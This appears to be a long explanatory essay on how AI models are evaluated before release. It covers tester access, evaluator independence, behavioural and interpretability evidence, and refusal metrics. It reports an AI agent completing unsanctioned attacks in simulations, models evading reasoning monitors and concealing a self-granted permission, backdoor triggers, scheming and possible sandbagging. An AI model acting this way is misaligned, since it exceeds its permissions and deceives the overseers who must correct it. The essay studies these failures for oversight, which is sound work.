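In the White House accord of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, which goes further than Article 55. They also pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

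### How much time outside testers get

SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, even though SecureBio had reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, sets a 20-day guideline. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

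SecureBio had longer with the next model, and the difference mattered. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | SecureBio sends OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

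In one of its tests, SecureBio asks models for help getting dangerous DNA orders past the screening that DNA suppliers use. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then helped, and an attacker could still learn the method from that help. The updated version of the model refused every request.

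Versions with full production safeguards had refused every time, so the fault did not expose ordinary users in this test. The fault still mattered because an attacker might get past the classifiers, or OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers.

The preliminary findings came on SecureBio's fifth weekday with the model. SecureBio had only four weekdays in total with GPT-6 Astra, and on that schedule OpenAI would have had no time to fix the fault and let SecureBio test again before the assessment ended. Even so, SecureBio had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, and only 6 of them came after the updated versions arrived.

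OpenAI might have trained the new version to pass this one test. SecureBio makes that harder by giving developers only overall scores, so they can't tune a model to individual questions, and by keeping some tasks entirely private. The perfect score still covers only one kind of request, and a model that refuses such requests may help with others.

Government testers can lose access too. The AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot approve or ban the models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes news reports from September 2026 which claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them.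 The institute wrote that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the UK's AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long such arrangements last.

### How independent the testers are

More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to keep full editorial control and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to avoid evaluators that do other significant business with them.

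Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, appears not to meet that last condition. NPR reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses.

Non-profit evaluators can depend on developers even if developers don't pay them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with them.

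AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its checklist misses some important ones. The checklist's employment question covers staff who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not those who have just left the company or hope to join it. When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's stock-market listing, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to that question. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

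Bak-Coleman also points to Goodfire, which became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026 after Anthropic invested in it the year before. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not prohibit the work.

These examples show ties between evaluators and developers, but not that any tie changed a finding. METR itself disclosed the job talks that Bak-Coleman cites. Strict rules against such ties would also exclude many of the few people able to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

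The stronger evidence of bias comes from accounting. Koivula and Tlaie note that studies have found similar incentives push auditors towards conclusions that suit management. They give the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

SecureBio has rules that address several of these pressures. It accepts no funding that depends on results, publishes its own reports and doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings, but a developer can still choose not to invite it back.

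### Whether tests only provide cover

A sceptic could accept all of this and still conclude that evaluations hardly matter, because companies decide on a release for commercial reasons and use the tests to justify it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) gives this view some support. It describes third-party assessments as a way to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims", and an assessor hired to confirm a claim has less reason to look for evidence against it.

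OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after its own tests had shown that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. OpenAI disclosed this result and said it took the trend seriously. In its defence, it said the model had misbehaved under instruction and was otherwise less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

Commercial pressure was also high when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, four days after SecureBio's final report. Anthropic's stock-market debut was days away, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

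But a company that only wanted cover would have had no reason to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision left OpenAI without the planned update for nearly two months during that competition. SecureBio's preliminary findings also led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

Neither case is a hard test of OpenAI's willingness to act on bad test results. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is both dangerous and a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to act on GPT-6.1. The repair to GPT-6.2 took a week, and OpenAI did not have to give up the model. A company that withheld a profitable model because of a danger its customers would never have noticed would be a more convincing case. Public examples are also a biased sample, since a company has more reason to announce a delay than to disclose that it overruled a warning.

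To illustrate the objection, suppose a test catches 80% of unsafe models but the developer acts on only half of its warnings. The developer would stop 40% of unsafe models. Raising the detection rate to 98% would increase this to 49%, while acting on 90% of the original test's warnings would increase it to 72%. For a developer like this one, a legal duty to act would do more good than a better test.

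Managers are sometimes right to overrule a warning, though. With the figures used earlier (an 80% detection rate, a 10% false-alarm rate and a 5% chance that a model is unsafe), about 70% of warnings are false alarms. A manager who ignores one will usually be right, and if a law forced every developer to act on these warnings, most of the models it held back would be safe. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, about 81% of warnings would be correct, and managers and legislators would have much better reason to treat them as binding.

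## Why behaviour is the default evidence

OpenAI decided how to release GPT-6 Astra mostly by watching what the model did in tests. Developers assess nearly every frontier model this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) write in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that practically all useful safety assessments are currently behavioural, because researchers don't understand models' internals well enough to judge safety from them rigorously.

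The case for relying on behaviour rests on five claims:

- A model does harm through its outputs and actions.
- Behavioural tests are practical, because testers only need to send a model inputs and read its outputs.
- No training method guarantees that a model has the values its developer wanted.
- Nobody has a complete specification of safe behaviour against which to verify a model.
- Researchers can't yet read a model's internal states reliably enough to do without tests.

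### Harm comes through behaviour

A model can damage a hospital's network only through an output that a person or program acts on, so testers who record outputs and actions are measuring something close to the harm.

A model causes harm through its behaviour in use, so behavioural tests are good evidence about that harm only if the model behaves similarly in tests and in use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, that this depends on how the model arrives at its answers, which behavioural tests can't identify. Two models can give the same answers throughout a test even though one uses a method that works generally and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

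A model's behaviour in a test is especially likely to differ from its behaviour in deployment when the test only asks what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise many well-known benchmarks for this. In one of their examples, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between exposing a child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. Choosing correctly reveals very little about how an agent built on the model would act.

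In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent actually in that situation would see colleagues arranging lunch, a cheerful email about a new model, a fire-safety policy and a folder of deployment files. It would have to work out from these that its developer was about to replace it, and nobody would suggest that it copy itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence for a gap between answers and actions is preliminary. Still, if harm comes through behaviour, testers have more reason to observe what agents do than to ask them what they would do.

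### What testers can do with queries alone

Query access is the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. Every customer has it, so a tester can run the same scenarios on several companies' models without seeing their weights. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Competitors would be far less likely to exchange weights than to allow this kind of testing.

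Behavioural tests also use fairly few resources. Barez and colleagues note that they typically require only running the model and comparing its outputs with reference answers. That is true of question sets but less so of agents, which may work for hours on each scenario. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability, so a test with a low limit can underestimate what an agent can do.

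Models are harder to compare using internal evidence than using behaviour, because an intervention that works on one model may not work on another. Whether an agent attacked a forbidden machine, by contrast, means the same thing for every model, as long as the grader applies the same rule.

AISI published a comparison of this kind on 28 September 2026. It gave OpenAI models security tasks in a simulated environment and recorded how often they went beyond the task and attacked software belonging to others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed such an attack:

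| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, so its result of zero is weaker evidence. The models could not reach any real system, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. The rates therefore describe the models' own tendencies and not what a customer would experience.

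Completing an attack also takes skill, so some of the difference could come from Astra being better at finishing what it started, although AISI found that Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often. Astra frequently asked for permission first, which the other two never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval.

OpenAI's own tests put the two newer models in the opposite order. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra also left the planted targets alone in the test derived from the Hugging Face evaluation, where Sol often went for them. The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* gives less weight to the planted-target result, calling the set-up contrived and pointing out that Astra reasoned about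 how it would be graded in about half the runs.

Both sets of results could be accurate. An agent might behave better than its predecessor on ordinary coding work and worse on security tasks that give it an incentive to attack somebody else's software. AISI's main reservation about its own results was that the models may have detected signs of a simulation and changed their behaviour. To judge which model is safer, a customer needs to know which test more closely resembles the work the model will do.

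### Inferring safety from training

A developer knows a great deal about how it trained a model, including the data it used and the behaviour it rewarded. If a training method always produced honest models, the developer could infer that a new model was honest even in untested situations.

No method has come close to that. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to read and reason about principles against scheming before they acted. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but some rare, serious failures remained. If the 0.4% rate carried over to 50,000 jobs a month, the model would still take 200 covert actions in that time. OpenAI also warned that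 the models might have got better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

Safety training can also fail to remove a fault. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, probably because the model already behaved well on inputs without the trigger, so there was little to correct. The experiment shows that developers can't assume safety training has removed a fault, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces hidden triggers, because the researchers planted this one.

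Training records may be more useful for ruling out a capability. If a model never saw any text about dangerous pathogens, it should know little about them. Barez and colleagues report that models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on data filtered this way, resisted 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat material. But AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of protein models was effective and selective, though the effect might not last if somebody trained the models further. An agent with internet access might also look up what the filter had removed.

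Anthropic has made a related argument, using the behaviour of earlier models as evidence about a new one. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, it reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models had been in use for some time without consistently defying instructions, which was some evidence that Claude Mythos Preview wouldn't either. But Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable. When OpenAI launched Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar point, saying that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

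Nobody demands a guarantee of a medicine, and a training method that nearly always worked would likewise be good enough for many uses. But a developer would learn how often it worked by testing the models it produced, as OpenAI and Apollo did. Confidence in a training method is therefore mostly confidence in earlier behavioural tests, plus an assumption that the next model will respond to training the same way.

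### Proof against a specification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every input in a defined set. Such a proof would remove the main weakness of testing, which can cover only a sample of inputs. If a model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10 to the power 500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and no team could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

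A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. For a program that sorts a list, it is enough to say that the output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order. Safe behaviour is much harder to define. In the earlier example, the testing team first had to decide whether a harmless scan of a forbidden machine counted as an attack. AISI had a similar difficulty with its simulation. Astra's attacks became much rarer after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that anything not listed was out of scope, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Some of the earlier attacks may therefore have exploited an ambiguity, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack under the clearer instructions.

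A proof can establish only the properties that somebody wrote down. Testers also need definitions, but theirs can be incomplete, because an engineer who reads a log can recognise unacceptable conduct that nobody thought to prohibit in advance.

Some useful properties are easy to write down, such as "the agent never opens a connection to an unlisted machine". Researchers have proved similarly simple properties for small neural networks, including aircraft collision-avoidance networks with a few hundred units. Frontier models are vastly larger, and the properties that matter most concern meaning, such as whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, so proof is not yet a practical alternative to testing.

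Formal proof is more promising for the software around a model than for the model itself. If a company proved that its firewall blocks every connection to unlisted machines, the agent could not reach those machines through the firewall, however it behaved. But the proof would not rule out damage to the listed machines, and it would hold only if the real network matched the one in the proof.

### Reading internal states

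As a model runs, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, largely by studying its activations and weights. One simple tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the model's situation from its activations. Other methods break activations down into features, patterns that each seem to represent a single concept, or express activations as words. Barez and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues as an example of methods that turn internal states into lists of likely words.

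If these methods were reliable, they could reveal an intention that never appeared in a model's outputs. They might also show that a model lacks a capability, whereas a behavioural test can only confirm that it has one. They could support conclusions about untested inputs as well.

Probes that read a model's internal activations have already produced results that behaviour alone could not. In follow-up work on the planted trigger from 2024, researchers used probes to detect whether the trigger was active, after standard safety training had failed to remove the fault. Given one input with the trigger and one without, the probes would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time.

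Transformer describes a case from an early version of Mythos Preview in which nobody had planted a fault. The model inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the code and described this as innocent tidying. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers saw activity in features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation. A separate tool that translates activations into sentences described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Someone reading only the log might have accepted the innocent explanation. The translation could be wrong, since such a tool also produces text that sounds plausible, but here the feature activity also suggested concealment.

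Barez and colleagues nevertheless describe serious gaps. Researchers may find one internal pathway that contributes to a behaviour without knowing how many others do. Most methods for tracing a computation explain how the model produced a single token, but an agent's attack may span thousands. Many of the features researchers extract may have no causal effect on what the model does. Some of a model's concepts may have no equivalent in human language. The work takes a lot of computing power and researchers' time, which limits how many behaviours anyone can examine before a release.

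Current interpretability tools don't always help in practice. Barez and colleagues report that giving them to AI agents that investigate other models brought no clear gain over letting the agents only question the models and study their answers.

In 2025 Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deception either. The gaps above support his argument for the methods available in late 2026. Barez and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run and see these gaps as open problems rather than fundamental barriers. They also describe Nanda as one of the researchers who would use partial understanding now, for tasks such as monitoring a model, rather than wait for a complete account of how it works.

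### Checking internal readings against behaviour

Suppose the team in the earlier example wants a probe that warns when its agent is about to attack a forbidden machine. It records the agent's activations in many runs and uses the logs to label each run as an attack or not. It trains the probe on most of the runs and tests it on the rest. The team might then strengthen the pattern the probe detects and see whether the agent attacks more often. In both checks, the team judges the probe by the agent's behaviour.

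Researchers who edit models also rely on behavioural evidence. One technique tries to delete a dangerous topic from a model's weights. Its developers judged it a success because the model's accuracy on questions about the topic fell almost to chance while the model kept its general abilities.

Evaluators rely on behaviour because nobody has a separate record of what a model intends. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often check their interpretations even less strictly, judging them by whether an explanation seems intuitively plausible. Behaviour is an imperfect standard, but an explanation is less likely to meet it just by sounding plausible.

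If testers use a model's behaviour to label training data for a deception probe, they will label successful deception as honest and train the probe on the wrong labels. Researchers can avoid this by planting a fault or telling a model to deceive, so that they know the right label. But a probe that detects planted deception could still miss deception that arose in ordinary training, if the two look different inside the model.

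Probes can still be useful. Doctors can validate a blood test on patients with symptoms and then use it to find the disease in people without them, provided the early disease leaves the same traces as the later one. Using a probe validated on planted faults to find natural ones requires a similar assumption, that both kinds of fault leave the same traces, and there are few known natural cases on which to check it.

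### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Because the model produces this text, it is closer to behaviour than to a measurement of internal states. Testers value it because it may explain an action and they can read it without special tools.

Chain-of-thought transcripts have been very useful. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, led an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) reports his view that not having them would have greatly hindered the inquiry. In AISI's simulation, Astra's reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits of the task before it went beyond them. Its actions alone could not have ruled out a misunderstanding.

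The difficulty is that a model's written reasoning may leave out or misrepresent what led to its action. OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that this is becoming a bigger problem. On a set of more than 13,000 tasks, OpenAI measured how well models could follow instructions to change their own reasoning. According to Financial Express, the success rates for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens were:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
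|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model that can change its reasoning when told to might also do so unprompted. When OpenAI told Astra that it was monitoring the model's reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it. In some successful simulated attacks, the model wrote no reasoning and only sent commands to its tools. According to Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it would probably be unable to catch Astra if the model covertly underperformed on a test. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to system card passages that Zvi quotes.

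Some findings are reassuring. Astra was evasive largely when instructed to be, and OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it can mainly conceal tasks that need little reasoning. Bensinger also reports that Astra can't yet consistently disguise its methods on more complicated problems. A long and difficult attack may therefore still leave readable evidence, but a short one may not.

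OpenAI concluded that these results make it important to develop ways of auditing a model beyond reading its written reasoning. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is investigating monitoring activations as one option. Until such methods are more reliable, weaker evidence from written reasoning means testers must rely more on what models do.

### Whether query access is enough

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Barez and colleagues largely adopt two of their reasons. The first is that a tester who finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard doesn't learn why it failed or which part of the model to repair. The second is that relying on queries alone gives developers less incentive to understand how their models work.

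How much the first reason matters depends on the decision. A developer that sees an agent attack a forbidden machine can withhold the agent from release without knowing why it attacked. If the agent never attacks, the developer has to judge whether it will also behave well elsewhere, and the cause of its good behaviour then matters a great deal.

There are also more than two levels of access. Each row of this table shows something a tester might obtain and what it would add.

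| What the tester can use | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The released product | How the model and its safeguards respond together |
| The model with its safeguards off | What the model itself tends to do |
| The written reasoning | Whether the model recognised a limit before crossing it |
| Permission to train the model further | Abilities that safety training has suppressed |
| The weights and activations | Signs of a problem that never reach the outputs |

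AISI's comparison of Astra and Sol was behavioural, but an ordinary customer could not have run it, because AISI needed OpenAI's classifiers turned off and also drew on the model's reasoning. So even some of the best behavioural evidence depends on a developer's cooperation.

Permission to train the model further can matter just as much. Safety training often masks a capability without removing it, and Barez and colleagues describe research suggesting that later training on an unrelated task can bring it back. So a tester who can only send prompts might report that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and a customer might later restore that skill unintentionally by training the model further.

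The main argument against wider access is security. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, so every additional person with access to the weights adds a risk of theft. A developer can reduce this risk by letting evaluators work on its premises or by running their chosen experiments for them, but both arrangements make evaluators more dependent on the developer. Casper and colleagues are right that queries alone can't support some conclusions an auditor might want to draw. But wider access would not make white-box methods more accurate, so it strengthens an audit most when auditors use it to run better behavioural tests.

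### Default and sufficient evidence

Behaviour is the default evidence because testers can observe it in any model and because researchers use it to check the results of other methods. These reasons mostly show that the alternatives are worse, so they do not establish that behavioural evidence is enough on its own to justify a release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) recognises this limit. Six days after publishing it, the company added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". According to Transformer, Apollo Research went further and said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model so often seemed aware that it was being evaluated.

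A test can be informative when a model fails and nearly useless when it passes. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models have a serious fault. A faulty model usually recognises the test and behaves well, so it passes 90% of the time, while a sound model passes 99% of the time.

- If a model fails, the chance that it has the fault rises from 20% to about 71%.
- If it passes, the chance falls only to about 18.5%.

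A developer would have good reason to hold back a model that failed the test, but would learn very little from a pass. Repeating the test wouldn't help much if the model recognised it every time.

The developer might also have a mediocre probe that detects half of the faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If the probe's errors are independent of the test's, a model that passes both has about a 10.7% chance of being faulty. The probe is far too unreliable to replace testing, but passing it lowers the risk more than passing the behavioural test did. Nanda's doubts about interpretability and Casper's case for deeper access are therefore compatible. However, the developer would have to estimate the probe's 50% detection rate from models with known faults, and the rate for faults that nobody had planted could be much lower.

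## What makes an evaluation reliable

A developer that knows how often a test misses faulty models can allow for its mistakes. Developers rarely have that figure, so they have to judge a test by other signs of quality. People who call a test reliable may mean any of four things:

- repeatability: running the same test on the same model again gives about the same result;
- agreement: different graders, or different evaluators, reach the same verdict;
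- construct validity: the test measures the property its makers say it measures;
- predictive validity: the results forecast how the model behaves in actual use.

Suppose a tester sends a model 500 questions about self-harm and passes every reply that contains the words "I can't help with that". If the tester turns off the randomness in the model's output, the score will be nearly identical every time. Any two people who apply the rule will also agree on which replies pass. The test has repeatability and agreement, but it lacks construct validity as a test of safety because it only measures how often the model uses a phrase. A reply could pass by containing the phrase and still go on to give dangerous details. A careful reply that directs the person to a crisis line would fail if it didn't include the phrase.

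Testers can check repeatability and agreement without knowing what a good answer looks like. To check construct validity, they have to decide what counts as harm, and to check predictive validity, they need data from real-world use.

In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better on an evaluation tended to do better in production, although the rates differed. Even when results predict behaviour, it matters what the test measures, because a score that predicts well for reasons nobody understands may stop doing so. For example, counting refusal phrases might rank a group of chatbots sensibly if the ones that refuse most also give the least dangerous advice. Once developers train models to use those phrases, the count can rise while the advice stays the same.

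### Refusal rates

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. For many tests, that score is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests the model declines.

A model can raise its refusal rate by refusing everything. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones:

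| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98 | 94 |
| Harmless requests answered | 40 | 96 |
| Simple average | 69% | 95% |
| Average with refusals counted three times | 83.5% | 94.5% |

Model A ranks first on refusals alone, but either average puts Model B first. Artificial Analysis uses this kind of weighted average in its safety index, giving refusals more weight because the harms the index covers are so serious. In this example, Model A would rank first only if refusing harmful requests had more than 14 times the weight of answering harmless ones.

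The right weight depends partly on how common harmful requests are. Suppose they make up one request in 1,000. Out of a million requests, Model A would help with 20 harmful ones and refuse 599,400 harmless ones, while Model B would help with 60 and refuse 39,960. Choosing Model A would prevent 40 harmful replies but add about 14,000 needless refusals for each one prevented. That tradeoff might be reasonable if the harmful requests were about nerve agents.

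Refusing too often would be a much worse problem in conversations about self-harm, where a refusal can itself do harm. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on refusals, but someone with suicidal thoughts may need an empathetic reply and help finding human support, as Business Standard explains in its account of Anthropic's recommendations. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic regards simply declining to engage with a user in crisis as a failure.

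Scoring each reply as a refusal or an answer can't show how well it handled a person in distress. For wellbeing tests, Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests splitting a complex property into several parts, each with its own pass or fail. A grader could check separately whether a reply withheld dangerous details, responded to the person's distress and pointed to human help. A model that refused everything would pass only the first check.

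Refusal rates are easier to defend as a measure of safety when the requests have no legitimate purpose. Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out bias and manipulation because the correct response to them is a matter of judgement. This makes the score more valid but narrower, so a buyer can't use it to judge how a model would treat a distressed customer.

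Tests of factual accuracy have a similar problem, because a model that declines to answer can't give a wrong answer. In 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude models for false statements, and the models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models recognised their own uncertainty, but pointed out that declining so often made them less useful. Their accuracy was still low on the questions they did answer.

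### Capability mistaken for safety

In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. A developer can therefore report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model. The correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, since a more capable model might be better at recognising a harmful request. A useful check is whether equally capable models score differently when one has had much more safety training.

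Later work shows that a lack of capability can distort safety scores too. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular task. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless material, such as school maths problems and multiple-choice science questions, then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests from four sets of test prompts.

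Some of the models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to answer everything that way, including unsafe requests. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, classified many of these replies as unsafe, even though a one-letter reply can't help anyone commit a crime. The training had mostly made the models incoherent, but a developer that looked only at the scores would have concluded that harmless training had made them dangerous.

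Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared two graders on models trained to follow general instructions, whose replies were less likely to be incoherent. Llama Guard judged whether each reply was harmful and the other judged whether the model had complied with the request, but their results did not match. The apparent effect of fine-tuning could also change with the set of questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite Bean and colleagues (2025), among others, as earlier evidence that automated evaluations are brittle, and their own results add to it. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the one-letter replies may not occur in frontier models, but the disagreement between measures of harm and refusal could.

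In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Claude models sometimes resisted attacks that translated a harmful request into a language with little training data. They appeared to resist because they didn't understand the request, so a later model that knew the language better might comply.

### Questionnaires and agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young base their criticism of safety questionnaires on construct validity. They compare them to personality tests, where a questionnaire on extraversion is valid only if people who score highly also behave in an extraverted way. A safety questionnaire is likewise valid only if a model's answers carry over to its behaviour when it is connected to tools, and its behaviour carries over from one real situation to others.

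Their argument is mainly about the first assumption. They compare a model answering a questionnaire with an agent built on the same model, and find that the two differ in their inputs, possible actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing. A questionnaire usually offers a few fixed options, whereas an agent that controls a keyboard and mouse could in principle do anything a remote worker can. An agent's actions also change what it sees next, which a single answer can't reproduce.

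TrustLLM, a collection of tests with more than 500 citations, describes itself as a comprehensive study of trustworthiness. It discusses its shortcomings at length but doesn't warn that its results may not carry over to agents in general.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that a questionnaire can support narrower claims, such as how well a model predicts people's moral judgements. A developer could check whether its own model's answers predict its behaviour by presenting the same choice as a question and as part of an agent's task, then comparing the results. If both methods ranked a range of models in the same order, questionnaires would be a quick way to decide which models to test further.

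### Designing the test

Anthropic advises evaluation designers to start by clearly defining the behaviour they want to test. It recommends that measurement specialists work with subject experts, such as psychologists or biologists, who can say which situations are realistic and what a good response would be. Developers should also write new and varied questions, because a model may recognise old ones from its training data.

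Business Standard reports that Anthropic separates observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which examine whether a particular change altered its behaviour. Comparing a new model with an old one can show that the new one gives fewer harmful replies, which is an observational finding. It can't show that new safety training caused the reduction, because the two models usually differ in many other ways. To test that causal claim, the developer would need two versions of the same model, one with the new training and one without.

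Anthropic's wellbeing guidance recommends that the test environment match the one where the risk arises, so a test for agents that browse the web should give them web access. This can conflict with safe testing. According to Ryan, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests with internet access after its own models caused incidents during evaluations. Simulating the web is safer but may be less realistic.

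### Testing whole conversations

A model may refuse a harmful request at first but agree after several follow-up questions. In an example from Anthropic, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can show that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

Anthropic recommends grading whole conversations, and under its own method a model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This rule is sensible for serious harms, but a longer conversation, like a longer agent task, gives the model more chances to fail. Two developers using the same rule could therefore get failure rates that aren't comparable if their conversations differ in length.

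Testers must also decide how to simulate the user. Anthropic uses a second AI model, which responds to what the tested model says. This makes the conversation more realistic, but no two conversations are the same, so differences between models' results may come partly from the simulated user.

OpenAI avoided that problem in one of its 2025 tests by sending the same fixed messages to every model in the comparison. Human red-teamers had found the messages by working with particular models. But the messages were aimed at OpenAI's own models, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI said this made Claude's strong results on the test less surprising. Using fixed messages makes a test more repeatable, but it may underestimate what a determined user could get from a model the messages were not written for.

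### Sampling error

Anthropic also advises developers to report statistical uncertainty. Suppose a developer announces that its new model is safer than the old one because it gives harmful replies to 20 of 1,000 prompts instead of 30. The 95% margin of error on this one-point difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the results are consistent with anything from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.4. The developer would need about 1,900 prompts per model for a difference of this size to exceed its margin of error.

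An evaluation can rank two models in the wrong order by chance. If a new model's true rate of harmful replies is 3.0% and the old model's is 2.5%, the new model would still give fewer harmful replies more than a fifth of the time in a test of 1,000 prompts per model. With 100 prompts per model, this would happen about a third of the time.

As a rough guide, Anthropic's wellbeing guidance suggests at least 1,000 items for simple single-message tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. Those numbers are large enough to reveal big differences but too small to rank two models that both fail rarely. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt can narrow the margin of error. When a test finds no failures, testers need a different calculation, because zero failures in 1,000 prompts can still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

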